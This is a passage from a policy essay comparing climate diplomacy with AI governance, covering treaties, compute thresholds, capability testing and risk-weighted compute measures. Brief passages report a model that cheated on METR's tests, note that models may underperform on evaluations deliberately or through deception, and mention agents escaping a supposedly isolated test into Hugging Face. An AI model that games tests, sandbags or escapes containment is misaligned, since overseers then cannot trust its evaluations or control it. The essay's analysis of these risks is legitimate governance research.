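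Closer ties with the industry would make the panel look less independent, and its independence has already been questioned. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close links to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains why such charges matter in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence, and that a panel that fails to balance the two loses its authority and declines.

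Even so, copying the panel is the easiest of the three steps to defend. A shared assessment helps most countries, including many rich ones, because they lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. It also costs little, and no government has to give anything up to take part.

### A regular conference

Climate diplomats began negotiating before scientists firmly agreed that people were responsible for warming. The first annual UN climate conference met in Berlin in 1995, while Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, dates the very strong scientific consensus to 2001. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, told the delegates in Berlin not to close their eyes to the problem, and two years later governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, with binding emissions cuts for industrialised countries. Perlo, a policy analyst, offers this history as an answer to people who would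 put off any agreement on AI until the experts stop arguing.

The AI summits began well but have produced no binding limits. At Bletchley Park, the United States and China both signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release any system they could not keep below those levels. The Paris summit of February 2025 brought in many more countries and subjects, including AI's use of energy and water and the need for tools in less common languages. Its declaration was weak, and the United States and Britain still refused to sign it. India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and kept the broad agenda.

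Perlo wants governments to use the summits to start drafting enforceable agreements now, so that a text is ready when the risks become concrete. He points out that the climate conferences took 21 years to reach the Paris Agreement of 2015, whose central commitments on emissions are not binding. He also advises negotiators to check what their legislatures will accept, which the Kyoto negotiators failed to do.

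The software entrepreneur Steve Newman takes a more hopeful view of the same history in his 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, published in Second Thoughts. In 1975, solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they do today, and replacing fossil fuels must have looked hopeless. Solar power is now cheaper than coal. Newman gives some of the credit to people who spent decades building organisations, winning over politicians and refining policies before anyone was ready to adopt them. Many of the better provisions in the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which included hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy, came from groups that had been at work for years.

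He wants people worried about AI to do the same. He thinks they should form a broad coalition, so that those who fear job losses and those who fear extinction don't fight each other. They should avoid messages of doom, which he thinks push people away, and pursue small early victories, such as a rule requiring hidden watermarks in AI-generated content. He expects a patchwork of rules rather than one elegant policy, because carbon pricing has proved hard to enact and most progress on emissions came from a mix of standards, subsidies and research grants.

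Newman concludes from the climate record that campaigners should be patient, and Perlo concludes that there is no time for patience. They differ mainly over how much time is left. Newman thought in 2023 that the disruption of the next few years would resemble problems societies already know how to handle, and that the serious risks would come later. But he also lists, as a difference between the two problems, that AI is likely to move faster than the climate, possibly much faster. If it does, a movement that needs 50 years will arrive too late, although the organisations he wants would still be useful to anyone who had to write rules in a hurry. In both cases people must act before the worst harm appears, but the comparison does not show how quickly.

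### A binding treaty: ozone and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a global environmental treaty that worked. Governments signed it to stop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, from damaging the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. At first it required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs, but governments soon strengthened it to a complete phase-out. Every UN member state joined, and the world has stopped making and using about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers.

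Scientists had warned about CFCs since 1974, and in 1985 a British team reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. The evidence that CFCs caused it became conclusive only around the time countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and they tightened its limits afterward. Chemical companies, led by DuPont, could make substitutes and expected to profit from them. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a fund that richer countries paid into. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a government had little to gain by refusing to join.

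The Kyoto Protocol, ten years later, had few of these advantages. Substitutes for coal and oil were expensive, and members had no trade penalty to use against outsiders. China signed but, as a developing country, did not have to cut its emissions. American politicians saw that the treaty would limit their own economy but not a competitor's use of coal, and the United States never ratified it. Perlo says that many countries also missed their targets. However, the countries that stayed in met them overall, if one counts the credits they bought from each other and the collapse of Soviet industry after 1990, but the world's emissions kept rising.

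An AI treaty negotiated today would resemble Kyoto in that experts disagree about the size of the danger and developers have no safer product that they expect to sell more profitably. Newman doubts that safe AI will ever beat unsafe AI on cost, and suggests that the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons may be a better model in that respect. The payments to poorer countries would be easier to copy, since rich countries could offer access to computing power, expertise and the benefits of AI.

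Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. But the United States already limits sales of its best chips to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that this will continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China would therefore have no reason to join to avoid the penalty. The United States would have to offer to lift the restrictions in exchange for limits that it could verify.

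### Broughel's lessons from Kyoto

James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, takes the opposite lesson from Kyoto. His *Rules for Robots* (2023) compares the debate about AGI with the global warming debate of the 1990s and borrows questions that the institute's founder, Fred Smith, applied to Kyoto in 1997. Under this approach, someone facing a grave risk should ask first whether the danger is scientifically possible, then how bad it would be, and then whether policy can reduce it at a reasonable cost.

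Governments can choose prevention, which means regulation from above, or resilience, which means letting markets work so that society grows richer and can cope with a wider range of dangers. Broughel considers eight scenarios. AGI may be impossible, or possible but harmless. Otherwise the risk may be moderate or existential, and in each case the remedy may be infeasible, expensive or cheap. Resilience is the better strategy in four of the scenarios and either strategy might be better in the other four, so he concludes that resilience should be the default.

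Broughel argues that prevention might not be better even when the danger is existential and a remedy is cheap, because a ban or pause restrains the well-intentioned. It may hand the lead to a rogue state such as North Korea, or to terrorists who steal the technology, and so increase the risk it aims to reduce. He accepts that society might get only one chance with an existential risk and that extreme measures sometimes make sense, for instance against software that would probably make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. But he objects to advocates who start by assuming that strict rules are necessary. He also doubts the common proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, because the IAEA has had only mixed success, as Iran and North Korea show.

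Broughel's count of scenarios is a weak argument. In the four that favour resilience, there is either nothing to prevent or no way to prevent it, and the number of such scenarios does not indicate how likely they are. A government that thinks AGI is feasible and dangerous, and that a workable remedy exists, can ignore those four, and in the other four he leaves the choice open. His worry about North Korea is a better argument, but mainly against one country restraining itself alone. A treaty that covered the supply of chips would restrict rogue states too.

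Broughel wrongly claims that the United States roughly met what would have been its Kyoto target despite staying out of the treaty, citing a blog known for its doubts about climate science. The target was an average of 7% below the 1990 level over the years 2008 to 2012. American emissions in 2012, the lowest of those five years, were still a few per cent above the 1990 level. They had been falling since 2007, mainly because of the recession and cheap natural gas that replaced coal. A government cannot count on similar luck with AI.

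### Who would have to agree

Billions of people across every country cause carbon dioxide emissions, but far fewer take part in building the most advanced AI. The UN panel's members cite estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China another 15%, and that companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The chip supply chain has even fewer participants. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Perlo notes that India, Russia and Brazil matter a great deal for emissions but seem unlikely ever to dominate AI. In this respect AI looks more like CFCs, which a few chemical companies produced, than like carbon.

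The difficulty is what a government can gain by staying out. Suppose ten countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 10 to themselves, and each cut is worth 2 to every country. If all ten cut, each gains 20 and pays 10, for a net gain of 10. If one abstains, it gains 18 and pays nothing. The other nine still have a net gain of 8 each, so they have good reason to start without it. A climate treaty can therefore begin with some countries and add more later.

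With AI, a country that stays out of a treaty may gain power over those that hold back. Suppose two rival countries can each hold back or race. If only one races, it gains 8 and the other loses 8. Racing also endangers both countries. In the first row of the table, each country loses 6 from this danger if one races and 10 if both do. In the second row, these losses are 9 and 15. The numbers are invented to illustrate how much depends on the size of the danger.

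| | Both hold back | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate danger | 0 each | racer +2, other −14 | −10 each |
| Greater danger | 0 each | racer −1, other −17 | −15 each |

If the danger is moderate, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both lose 10. Holding back alone is the worst outcome, so neither will hold back without the other. If the danger is greater, a country does best by holding back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and races only if it expects the rival to race. Governments then need to detect cheating more than to punish it, and with a small number of data centres and chip factories to watch, they might manage that.

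Governments act on the danger they believe in, so if officials in both countries became convinced that the danger was large, the second row would describe their choice. This is the strongest reason for having a scientific panel, which could do more for a treaty than the negotiators can if governments trust it. But the example makes cooperation look easier than it is, because in it both governments know how large the danger is. In experiments, groups cooperate less well when they do not know where the danger begins.

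A small group of participants can also be harder to bring together than a large one if they are enemies. Perlo says the climate dispute over whether China counts as a developing country never carried the national security fears that drive the AI race. Other countries also cannot make up for an absent superpower. If the United States and China hold 90% of the computing power, a treaty among all the others would cover at most 10%.

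### Where matters stood in late 2026

In September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want companies to test advanced models before release and give independent evaluators access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability levels. Twenty-two leaders endorsed the call, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The call is not binding and does not specify which capability levels would count, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

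The UN has copied the climate panel, but for other institutions these leaders looked to the IAEA rather than a climate treaty. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. Stubb also prefers something like the IAEA within the UN, but the Romanian news site DCNews, in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* (2026), quotes him as wanting to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it has the UN's name on it. Støre would like the G7 and G20 to take up the idea because they are smaller and more focused.

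Two days after the launch, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This partly resembles the ozone treaty, which began with a limited cut and grew.

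In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff complains that the meeting gave the floor to the same executives who are racing each other, and argues that governments can move faster when they want to. Governments created the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and a task force against money laundering in 1989. The same essay also describes a more recent OECD effort to bring countries together on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which broke down after President Trump withdrew the United States.

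Trump and President Xi Jinping of China have meanwhile opened talks of their own. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after the two met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue aimed to have the two countries alert each other directly to serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but it would not limit what either country builds.

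At home, Trump has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on safety measures, which has no formal enforcement mechanism. Two weeks later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio, argued in an open letter that voluntary commitments are not enough. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days before the letter, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's existing AI law was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

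Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency, as quoted by Rediff, reported Xi's position in more general terms, that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The same day, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation and offered to help developing countries with AI, which is easier for China than limiting its own systems. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December,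 and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among their unresolved disputes.

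## Is there anything in AI to count as tonnes of carbon are counted?

Governments can charge every emitter the same price for carbon dioxide because each tonne does the same harm. People who want to tax or cap AI mostly propose to count compute, which officials can measure about as well as they measure carbon dioxide. A single price also requires that a FLOP does the same harm whichever company uses it, which is much more doubtful.

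### The case for compute

Compute, the number of operations used to train or run a model, is simple to count. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip released in 2020, can do up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week of nonstop work. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 41,000 of these chips busy for 90 days. Christoph likes compute as a measure because cloud companies already bill for it. Christoph adds that outsiders can verify compute much as inspectors measure carbon at the smokestack, whereas judging what a model can do is partly subjective.

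*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the fullest case for counting training compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models, which can do more damage if somebody misuses them or they pursue the wrong goals. Developers plan large runs carefully and know the total compute before they start, so a regulator can act before the model exists. A cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. A developer that cuts its compute to escape a rule usually ends up with a weaker model, which also reduces the danger. Because compute also tracks cost, a high enough limit would not affect universities and small firms. Assuming a fairly optimistic price for rented chips, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $7 million and one of 10²⁶ costs $70 million.

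There are also few developers to watch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year. Because the newest chips are scarce, the paper suggests selling them only to companies that accept oversight.

### How the laws use it

Several governments have written compute thresholds into law, meaning amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply.

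| Rule | Threshold | Main duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | from January 2028 |

The three state laws therefore share a threshold ten times as high as Europe's. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), only a handful of models exceeded it in July 2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Illinois also has a revenue test. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety plan and pay for an independent audit every year, according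 to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026).

None of these laws puts a price on compute or limits how much a company may use. The state laws centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In Europe, a company whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The company may argue that its model is safe enough to be exempt, whereas a steel company in the EU's carbon market can't avoid buying permits by arguing that its emissions are harmless. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally powerful.

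The laws also come at an earlier stage than a carbon tax, which depends on an estimate of the damage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that officials can make better policy later. It is even partly undecided which companies the law should cover.

California may soon go further. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom sent to the legislature in late 2026. One would let the state cap the compute that a company gives to AI systems doing AI research, to keep AI from improving itself too fast. Like a carbon cap, this would limit an activity. Enforcing it would be harder than metering chips, because a bill for chip-hours doesn't show whether the chips were used for AI research or for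 answering customers.

### The same compute, different danger

Heim and Koessler support thresholds but call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because it is linked to risk only through several loose connections. More compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually make it more capable, and a more capable model is usually more dangerous. The last connection is especially loose because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself.

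Suppose two companies each train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. One guards its model closely, and the other lets anybody download it. If the first has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance, their expected harms are $10 million and $100 million. A tax per FLOP that covers the total expected harm would charge each company $55 million. The careful company would pay $45 million too much and the careless one $45 million too little, and neither could lower its bill by becoming more careful. Weil prefers lawsuits for this reason.

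Compute is also a poor guide to risk when comparing different kinds of model. Specialised biology tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, but some could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. The American order therefore set a separate threshold for biology, a thousand times lower than the general one. Heim and Koessler are not sure that even this works, because data quality matters much more for biology tools and researchers know little about how the tools' abilities grow with compute.

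In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose different uses for three kinds of measure. They would use compute only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Tests of dangerous capabilities would trigger extra safety measures. They consider estimates of risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, the ideal basis for decisions, but still too unreliable to rely on alone.

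Compute doesn't have to track risk as closely when it is used to select models for scrutiny as when it is used to set a tax. If a harmless model crosses a threshold, the developer runs some tests, shows the results to the regulator and drops the precautions it no longer needs. Under a tax per FLOP, the developer pays the full rate whatever the tests show. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, also treats a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny, though its authors think courts might one day use compute as one sign that a developer should have foreseen a harm.

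Still, governments tax things that are only loosely tied to harm. A petrol tax charges drivers partly for crashes and traffic jams, although a litre burned on an empty road at night causes neither. An advocate of a compute tax could say, as Christoph does, that a rough price is better than none. But the distance a car can travel on a litre of petrol increases only a little each year, while the same amount of compute now produces a much more capable model than it did a few years ago.

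### Falling compute needs

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Ho and colleagues, several of them at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold fall each year. The data were noisy, and the plausible halving time ranged from five to 14 months. The law journal article reports a similar estimate of nine months. The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the European threshold, and includes a sixfold annual fall, slightly faster than halving every five months.

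| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for an equally good model two years later | Time for the need to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.9 years |
| 2.5 times (every 9 months) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 times (every 5 months) | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |

The last column also shows how long a model now at the American threshold would take to fall to the European one, if its developer could retrain it with better methods.

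When a steelworks becomes more efficient, it emits less carbon dioxide, so its tax bill and the harm it does fall together. A developer that learns to build the same model with fewer FLOP would also owe less tax, but the model would do just as much harm. At a tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP costs its developer $10 million in tax. Two years later, with the compute needed falling threefold each year, another developer could build an equally dangerous model and owe $1.1 million. The tax would even encourage this, because it would make research into more efficient training more profitable.

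The government could raise the rate ninefold to make up for the improvement. But developers keep their best methods secret, and they don't all improve at the same speed. A company still using the old methods would then pay the government $90 million for a model that did no more harm than one for which its rival paid $10 million.

Chips are getting cheaper too. *Certified Safe* (2024) forecast that training a model as capable as one at the American threshold, which then cost more than $150 million, would cost $1 million by 2028. If the compute needed halves every nine months, it falls about 40-fold in four years. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which makes each operation about 3.7 times cheaper over the same period. Together these cut the cost about 150-fold, in line with the forecast.

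A regulator who only wants a filter also has to decide what to do about this, and Heim and Koessler find no obvious answer. Lowering the threshold would keep it aimed at the same capabilities, but it would also bring in more and more small developers, who have less money for paperwork. Many of their models may turn out to be harmless once people understand them better or society has built up its defences, which would be a reason to raise the threshold. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks complained that a draft federal bill with a 10²⁵ threshold would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill's threshold would stay fixed while start-ups grew large enough to reach it.

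### What counts as training

Epoch AI found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 was the more capable model, so under a tax on training compute, OpenAI would have paid less for the stronger system. Epoch attributed the drop to OpenAI finding that it could gain more from extra training after the main run than from a bigger main run. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so GPT-5 may have been a brief exception to the trend.

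It does weaken Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice that regulators count only the main run, called pre-training, and leave out the later training that turns the result into a useful product. The later stages usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Other companies often do further training on a finished model, so counting it would mean measuring repeatedly. Heim and Koessler also accepted that these later stages can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model with a main run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the European threshold, could therefore perform like one with 10²⁶.

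Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count all the computing used to train a model. The EU's total includes later training and the computing used to generate artificial training data. California's includes later adjustments and modifications, as the Argentine newspaper La Nación reports in *Artificial Intelligence Act*. But the law journal article found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and published estimates usually cover only the main run. Two people counting honestly could therefore report different totals for the same model, which rarely happens with a tonne of coal.

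### Testing what a model can do

If compute is too indirect a measure of danger, a regulator could test a model's abilities instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have policies that call for more safeguards when a model passes certain tests, for instance in hacking or in helping with biological weapons. These tests measure something closer to the harms people fear. They also remain useful as training methods improve, because a model that learned to hack with a tenth of the compute still passes the hacking test.

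Heim and Koessler explain why tests are nonetheless a poor unit. Nobody can run them until the model is at least partly trained, so a developer can't use them to work out the tax on a planned training run. A small change in the wording of a question can change the score a lot. A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Developers can choose flattering tests or train a model to do badly on purpose, and a deceptive model might underperform without being trained to. A tax would give companies a strong reason to want low scores.

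Even a careful and independent tester can end up with several scores for one model. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. In June 2026 it published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on the tests. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

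So a tax proportional to the time horizon would have been at least 24 times higher under one scoring rule than under another. The low figure also doesn't show whether a model cheats when it is stuck, which a regulator would want to know because such a model may be more dangerous than an honest one with the same score.

### Weighting compute by risk

Christoph's permits combine the two approaches by adjusting a count of compute with a risk multiplier from independent tests. The price then reflects some of the difference between careful and careless developers, but the multiplier brings back the subjective judgements that he chose compute to avoid. An evaluator who sets a multiplier of 2 is claiming that each operation is twice as dangerous as usual, and Koessler and colleagues consider numerical estimates of this kind too unreliable to determine decisions.

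A more detailed scheme appears in a July 2026 paper that borrows from the rules on risky bank loans. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a measure called effective compute-at-risk for models that companies use internally:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the training compute. A measures how independently the model can act, and R measures how many people and other systems it can reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In his example, a company uses a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a research assistant. The model has many tools and a lasting memory but can't release software by itself, so A is 0.70. About 400 staff use it, and it can write to a system that feeds the company's products, so R is 0.15. Multiplying the three gives 3.15 × 10²⁵ weighted FLOP.

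The company has disclosed only some of what the model can do, so Mehta gives a range for each factor, 0.55 to 0.85 for A and 0.10 to 0.25 for R. He then uses the top of both ranges, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier in the example begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so withholding information puts the company in that tier. This gives every company a reason to disclose what its models can do, which an ordinary compute threshold doesn't.

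The score leads to controls on the model rather than a charge. Mehta checks it against two other measures: how thoroughly outsiders and staff have tried to break the model, and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. The example model has had 1,680 hours of testing, but most were by the company's own staff, whose hours count for less because they are not independent. The weighted total is 588 hours, against a required 1,000. The company must then limit the model's network access, stop it from writing to the product system, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

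The measure has two weaknesses as a unit of harm. The first is that Mehta defines A and R relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If a rival releases a system that is twice as autonomous, A for the research assistant drops from 0.70 to 0.35 and its score halves, although it is as dangerous as before. A tonne of carbon does not become less harmful because somebody else has emitted more. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, which makes sense for deciding which models need the most attention this year but not for setting charges on them.

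The other weakness is that multiplying by reach gives an isolated model a score near zero, however capable it is. To address this, Mehta sets a minimum value of R for highly capable models. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test that was supposed to be isolated, and under this formula they might have scored little more than the minimum until they got out.

He also expects companies to manipulate the numbers, as banks did when they used their own models to make their loans look safer. Banking rules now stop a bank's own calculation from falling below 72.5% of the standard one, and he proposes that AI companies publish both a standard score and their own. But he concedes nobody can check AI capability against a balance sheet, and that a critic could fairly call his measures estimates based on other estimates.

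His C is "effective" training compute, which usually means compute adjusted for better methods. Under that definition, if a company trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and it performs as well as an older model that took 10²⁵, the regulator records 10²⁵. This would cancel the drift, but the regulator would have to choose a test to decide when two models perform equally well, and so would face all the problems of testing. Heim and Koessler think effective compute could one day be a standard measure, somewhat as GDP per head is for economies. For now they advise regulators not to use it, because it has no agreed definition and outsiders can't check it without seeing company secrets.

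### The tonne is partly a convention too

An advocate of weighted compute could reply that carbon policy also depends on a constructed unit. Farms and gas wells emit methane, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but mostly breaks down within about a decade, so the rate for converting it into tonnes of "carbon dioxide equivalent" depends on the period chosen. By the IPCC's latest estimates, a tonne of methane from a gas well equals nearly 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century and just over 80 over 20 years. Governments chose a century, though physics did not require it. Carbon markets kept operating when the official figure rose from 21 under the Kyoto Protocol to 28 under the Paris Agreement.

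By that standard, the revoked American order already contained a conversion rate for AI, because its two thresholds treated one operation on biological data as equal to a thousand ordinary ones. An international panel could publish a longer list of weights, such as one for models that anyone can download and another for models that act without supervision, and revise it every year.

The reply is right that a unit needn't be natural to be useful, but the methane rate is much easier to agree on than a weight for AI would be. The two figures for methane differ by a factor of about three because they cover different time spans, and once governments have chosen a span, scientists nearly agree on the rest. The rate is also the same for every farm and gas well, however careful the owner is. About three-quarters of the world's greenhouse gas emissions are carbon dioxide and need no conversion. With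 AI, every operation would need a weight, and the weight would depend on the developer's methods, safeguards and choice of customers, much of which the developer keeps secret.

Governments could still agree on a table of weights and use it to choose which companies to inspect first. But if they used it to bill companies, a company could ask for evidence that its own operations did as much harm as it was charged for, and officials would have little to offer.

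## Does harm from AI rise steadily with the amount of AI?

Even if governments agreed on a unit for AI and could count it in every data centre, a single price per unit would be right only if each unit added roughly the same small amount of harm. Carbon dioxide comes close to that, but with AI most of the risk may come from whoever reaches a new level of capability first. The harm may also stay close to zero up to some level and then jump.

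### The first company and the followers

In a 2023 forum comment on the data tax that Sammet and Wale had proposed, James Lester wrote that a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, so together they should pay a thousand times as much. But the first company to train a more capable model than any before, he argued, adds a great deal of catastrophic risk because it moves the frontier, while a company that later trains something similar adds less. He thought that once GPT-5 exists, charging somebody $1 billion to train another model as powerful as ChatGPT makes no difference to that risk.

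On this view, the data tax would fall on the wrong companies. Sammet and Wale accept that a government could not tax GPT-4 retroactively, so OpenAI would owe nothing for having advanced the frontier, while its rivals would pay the full tax to catch up.

Lester also thought that there were too few AI companies to need a tax. Carbon taxes appeal to him because billions of people cause emissions and no official could rule on every car journey. He guessed that fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of winning the race to AGI, and that no more than about 20 could meaningfully advance AI. He proposed that countries instead pass a law requiring anyone who wants to train a model more powerful than the current best to get permission from an international body. He saw no argument for preferring a tax apart from the revenue.

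Lester sketched a levy whose threshold would rise with the size of the leading model. The developer of any new model with at least 30% as many parameters as the current leader would pay in proportion to how far the model exceeded that 30%. He called the details purely illustrative. Suppose the leader has 1 trillion parameters, so the levy starts at 300 billion. A company that trains a model with 2 trillion pays on 1.7 trillion. Its model is now the leader, so the levy starts at 600 billion, and a rival that trains a model of the same size pays on 1.4 trillion. The rival's bill is more than 80% of the first company's, although by Lester's argument it has added much less risk. A levy on only the parameters above the previous leader would fit his argument better, since the first company would pay on 1 trillion and the rival would pay nothing.

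A forum user, apparently one of the proposal's authors, replied that the comment was "well put" and clarified similar thoughts they had already been having, but did not defend the tax.

Lester admitted that his argument depends on the intuition that a model's danger comes mainly from its size relative to the frontier. This is plausible if the danger is that a new capability exists at all, but less so if each model has its own chance of causing an accident. If ten companies each train a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first adds 1 percentage point to the risk and the tenth adds about 0.9, so the risk rises nearly as steadily as harm from carbon does. Real models probably fall in between. Companies use similar methods, so if the first model of its kind turns out to be safe, the next ones probably are too. But a follower may have weaker safeguards, may publish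 its model for anyone to download, or may pressure the leader into hurrying. Lester is probably right that the pioneer should pay more, but a follower's fair share may be well above zero.

### Weitzman's rule for choosing between a tax and a cap

Economists' standard way to choose between a tax and a cap for a given kind of harm comes from Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He imagined an official who must set either a price or a quantity before knowing what it will cost companies to comply, and who can't change the choice for a while. If the official knew everything, a tax and a cap could achieve the same result, so they differ only because the official makes mistakes.

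Weitzman wrote about producing something good, such as clean air. For AI, the good thing would be restraint, measured for instance in units of compute that developers give up. Each further unit of restraint costs them more than the last, and C'' is the rate at which that marginal cost rises. Each further unit also brings the public less benefit than the last, and B'', a negative number, is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes. The official's error about marginal cost has a variance of σ². As an approximation for small errors, the advantage of a tax over a cap is:

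σ² × (B'' + C'') / (2 × C''²)

If the result is positive, the tax is better, and if it is negative, the cap is.

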